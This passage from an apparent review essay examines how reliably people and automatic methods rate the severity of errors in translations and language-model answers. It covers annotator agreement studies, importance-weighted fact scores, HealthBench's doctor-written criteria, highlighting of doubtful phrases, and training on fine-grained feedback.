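Where the marks overlapped, the severity labels therefore matched 58 percent of the time for the same annotators and 47 percent for different groups. About two thirds of all errors were minor, so random labels in those proportions would match 56 percent of the time. This comparison is rough because the errors in both sets of marks may have a different mix of severities. Still, it gives no sign that annotators agreed on severity more often than chance.

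Crowd workers are even less reliable. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked 124 of them to check short advertising summaries of hotels against the full descriptions and mark claims that were incorrect, misleading or impossible to check. Two workers marked each of 496 summaries, and the researchers scored how far their marks overlapped, with 1 meaning identical marks. The overlap was 0.34 for longer descriptions and 0.28 for shorter ones, and fell to 0.20 and 0.11 when the type of error also had to match. Only 24 percent of the workers passed both attention checks, one of which was a summary that gave a hotel in Dubai a view of the Hudson River.

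Schmidtová and colleagues also judged how 60 marked passages would likely affect the travel company that uses the summaries. They found no real error in 32. Customers would probably not complain about 13 and might complain about another 13. The remaining 2 were likely to lead customers to demand compensation or to damage the company's reputation. The crowd workers had not rated severity, so the study doesn't show whether they would have recognized those 2 as more serious. But it shows that serious errors can be rare among the passages people mark, which makes it hard for a reward model to learn about them from a small sample.

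### Replies to the objection

Raters who disagree about individual errors can still agree on which system is better. Kocmi and colleagues' new MQM scores and the earlier group's scores favored the same system in 95 percent of 78 pairs, even though one group had marked seven times as many errors as the other. Random disagreements largely cancel out over about 2,000 passages, but averaging does not correct for the kinds of error that all the raters tend to miss.

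Annotators may also not need such precise labels. Kocmi and colleagues tested a simpler procedure in which annotators mark each error as major or minor, without naming its type, and then give their own overall score from 0 to 100. These overall scores correlated better with the earlier group's MQM scores (0.23 in one run and 0.25 in another) than scores calculated from the same annotators' severity marks did (0.17 and 0.24). People who have just marked the errors may therefore weigh them at least as well as a fixed formula does. The procedure took a median of 34 seconds per passage, against 49 for MQM.

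The simpler procedure's weakness was in detecting errors. The researchers had replaced parts of some translations with random words, so that one sentence ended in "the meeting squirrels tense". Annotators using the simpler procedure marked only 56 percent of these planted errors, compared with 76 percent for those using full MQM, though some annotators may have lowered the score without marking the words.

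Other researchers have tried to raise agreement by changing how annotators work. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, had professional translators review and correct a finished set of marks. Translators who reviewed their own marks deleted about a tenth of them but added 30 to 41 percent more. Agreement between separate groups, measured by a score that reflects both location and severity, rose from 0.31–0.35 to 0.36–0.39 after a second pass over both groups' marks. Riley and colleagues attribute the improvement mostly to finding errors that annotators had missed the first time. Low agreement on severity labels is therefore partly due to one annotator marking errors that another has missed.

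A second pass by a person means paying an expert to read each text again. Starting from a language model's marks also improved quality, and took 2 to 12 percent less time than starting without marks. But annotators may trust wrong marks. When Riley and colleagues inserted false marks, translators deleted 82 percent of them in Chinese-to-English texts and 71 percent in English-to-German texts, but one translator left 79 percent unchanged.

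Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, added a language model's error marks to the simpler procedure and again planted random words, which they left unmarked. Annotators with this help marked 71 percent of the planted errors, compared with 56 percent without it. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, mainly because the model had already marked so many, while the time per passage fell only from 58 to 52 seconds. The correlation between different annotators' overall scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53. Although annotators with help marked more of the planted errors, they scored the undamaged translation above the damaged one only 76 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent without help.

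Comparing two translations side by side also makes annotators more consistent. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, studied errors shared by two translations of the same text. Annotators who saw one translation at a time marked the shared error the same way in both only 27 percent of the time for Chinese into English and 45 percent for English into German. When they saw both together, the figures rose to 67 and 79 percent. Counting only matches that also had the same severity label hardly changed any of these figures. A person's sense of severity therefore seems fairly steady within one round of work, though it may shift over two months or differ from someone else's.

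Agreement between annotators improved less, from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese-to-English translations and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English-to-German ones. The method may also help less with chatbots, because their answers to the same question share fewer mistakes than two translations of the same sentence do.

### Weighting claims by importance

Automatic scores, like raters who treat all errors alike, can fail to reflect how severe an error is. FActScore, a common method for scoring long answers, uses a language model to split an answer into short claims and check each one against a trusted source. The score is the share of claims that the source supports, so every claim counts equally. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tested how such scores change when the most important claim is false.

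To build the VITALERRORS test set, Wanner and colleagues collected 6,733 questions and had GPT-4o answer each in a paragraph. GPT-4o then made two altered copies of every answer, one with the key information removed and one with it falsified. For example, when the question is which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the false copy changes "Apache" to "Sioux" in the first sentence and leaves the rest unchanged.

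To give claims different weights, they had GPT-4o label each one as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, regardless of whether it was true. A general importance-weighted score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the source supports claim $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the claim's weight. FActScore sets every weight to 1. Wanner and colleagues' main alternative sets the weight to 1 for vital claims and 0 for the rest. Suppose an answer makes 22 claims, 4 of them vital, and one vital claim is false. FActScore gives it 95 percent, and the score for vital claims alone is 75 percent. Weights of 5 for vital claims and 1 for the others would give 87 percent.

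The results closely match this arithmetic. The table covers questions with a single correct answer. The unaltered answers to these questions contained an average of about 22 claims, 4 of them vital.

| | Unaltered answer | Key claim falsified |
|---|---|---|
| All claims supported (FActScore) | 82.6% | 76.6% |
| Vital claims supported | 72.8% | 48.7% |
| Answers with any vital claim unsupported | 45.0% | 89.5% |

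FActScore barely changes when an answer gets the main point wrong. Checking for any unsupported vital claim catches nearly all such answers, but it also flags 45 percent of the unaltered ones, either because GPT-4o had made mistakes of its own or because the source didn't cover a true claim. Importance labels helped much less for open-ended requests, such as those for short biographies. GPT-4o labelled about 11 of 29 claims as vital, and the score for vital claims fell only from 83 to 75 percent.

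None of these scores reflects a missing fact, because they measure only what an answer contains. Removing the key information left FActScore at about 83 percent. Wanner and colleagues therefore listed the vital facts an answer should contain. The share of these facts that answers covered fell from 52 to 27 percent after the removal.

The labelling needs one extra request to a language model per answer and no human raters. It addresses the problem of weighting all claims equally, but it ranks claims by their importance to the question rather than by the harm an error could do. If a parent asks for the dose of a medicine, the dose is vital. If the answer also wrongly says that the medicine is safe to combine with another drug, the labels might count that as a side remark, though the error could be just as dangerous. Wanner and colleagues also leave the exact weights open. They suggest the weights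 would have to reflect users' preferences, which would bring back the problem of how people judge severity.

### Criteria that doctors write in advance

In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, experts rate severity before anyone sees the answer. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 criteria for judging answers, nearly ten per conversation. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, a language model decides whether the answer meets each one, and the total is divided by the points a perfect answer would earn.

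For the question about fever medicine, a doctor might give 8 points for the right dose, 2 points for naming the guideline and its year, and −10 points for a dose that could poison the child. The answer with the wrong year would earn 8 of 10 possible points, a score of 0.8. The answer with the wrong dose would earn 2 points for the guideline and lose 10 for the dose, a score of −0.8.

This procedure addresses all three failures, at least for errors that the doctor has foreseen. The criterion specifies what to look for, so the grader doesn't have to notice unprompted that a dose is suspicious. The points determine how much each error counts, and friendly prose can't offset them unless a criterion rewards it. However, the largest penalty is only ten times the smallest.

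The grading also depends on the language model. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1's verdicts matched doctors' verdicts about as well as doctors' verdicts matched one another. That is a reasonable standard, but doctors and the model could both overlook the same errors. Most of the work is in having doctors write the criteria, after which a model can grade any number of answers. HealthBench tests finished models, so its scores don't measure how training on such criteria would change a model.

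### Highlighting doubtful passages

A general warning lowers people's accuracy ratings of false answers but doesn't identify which parts may be wrong. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) tested a more specific aid that colours parts of an answer from red to green according to how well a source supports them. In two experiments, 208 IBM employees each compared six designs with plain text, with the source always in view. In the first experiment, the answer listed films starring Beyoncé, and about half of it was wrong. The second used a medical question and one about human resources.

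Participants most liked the design that coloured every phrase. In the first experiment, it raised their rating of how easy the answer was to check from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 7, but it had no clear effect in the second. Colouring single words and adding numerical scores lowered that rating from 4.8 to 3.6 in the second experiment.

When every phrase was coloured, trust in the system rose from 2.6 to 3.3 in the first experiment and from 2.8 to 3.7 in the second, although the text still contained the same errors. People may reasonably trust a system more when it points out its own mistakes. Do and colleagues also report that people who had first thought the answer accurate lowered their trust after seeing the colours, while the others raised theirs. They suggest that the colours help people adjust their trust. But the group that lowered its trust had only 17 and 13 people in the two experiments,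 and groups chosen for unusually high first ratings tend to move towards the average anyway.

Do and colleagues measured only how easy checking felt, so the study doesn't show whether colouring helps people find errors. The colours were also more reliable than a real system's would be. The researchers assigned them by hand in the first experiment and calculated them from a correct version of the answer in the second, but a real system has to estimate them and would sometimes colour a false phrase green. The colours show how doubtful a phrase is, not how much harm it would do if wrong, so a wrong year and a wrong dose could be the same shade of red.

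### Training on located errors

Better ratings matter for training only if the model learns from them. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tested whether a model learns more when raters mark where the errors are. Crowd raters read answers to factual questions, with the relevant source passages beside them, and marked irrelevant or repetitive parts, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of these three problems and combined them:

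$$\text{reward} = \sum_k w_k \sum_j R_k(j) - \text{penalty for drift}$$

Here $R_k(j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to part $j$ of the answer, and $w_k$ is the weight the developer gives to the kind of problem that model $k$ scores. In the researchers' example, the sentence "It takes longer for water to boil at high altitudes" earns 0.3 for relevance and loses 0.5 because it is false. An overall preference would give one reward for the whole answer, without identifying which sentence was at fault.

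The same raters also compared answers in pairs, so Wu and colleagues could train one model on marked errors and another on preferences. The model trained on marked errors did better on all three problems in both human and automatic evaluation. Raters rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false statement, and better than they did on which answer they preferred. Marking errors in larger units, such as whole sentences, may therefore avoid some of the disagreement found in rating translations.

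Raters took about six minutes per question, at a cost of $1.65, either to mark the errors in one answer or to compare four answers with one another. Marking errors therefore cost about four times as much per answer.

In a separate experiment on offensive language, rewarding a model after each sentence instead of once for the whole text lowered the average toxicity score from 0.130 to 0.081. An existing classifier supplied the scores, so the gain came from locating the problem rather than from better human judgement.

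This method helps raters detect errors by giving them the sources and requiring them to look for them. It also lets the developer decide how much falsehood counts against relevance. However, it does not correct the equal weighting of minor and serious errors, because raising the weight for false statements increases the penalties for a wrong year and a wrong dose by the same factor. A developer could multiply the penalty for each false sentence by a severity label, but Wu and colleagues did not collect such labels.

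Sachdeva and colleagues later also trained a model on located errors without grading their severity. They used the experts' marks in HaluQuestQA to teach it to point out which sentences of an answer are incomplete and why. A second model then used this advice to rewrite the answer, and people preferred the rewritten answers to the baseline ones 84 percent of the time. But the training used only the marks for missing information, not those for factual errors, and the advice contained invented web references in about 20 percent of test cases.

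None of these trials compares a model trained with severity labels to one trained without them, so they can't show whether the labels make a model more accurate where errors do the most harm. The nearest evidence comes from an automatic judge, a version of Google's Gemini trained on MQM annotations, including their severity labels. It was one of two systems whose marks Riley and colleagues gave to translators. Its marks improved the translators' work, but people who started without any marks found 2.7 times as many errors as the two systems did on average.
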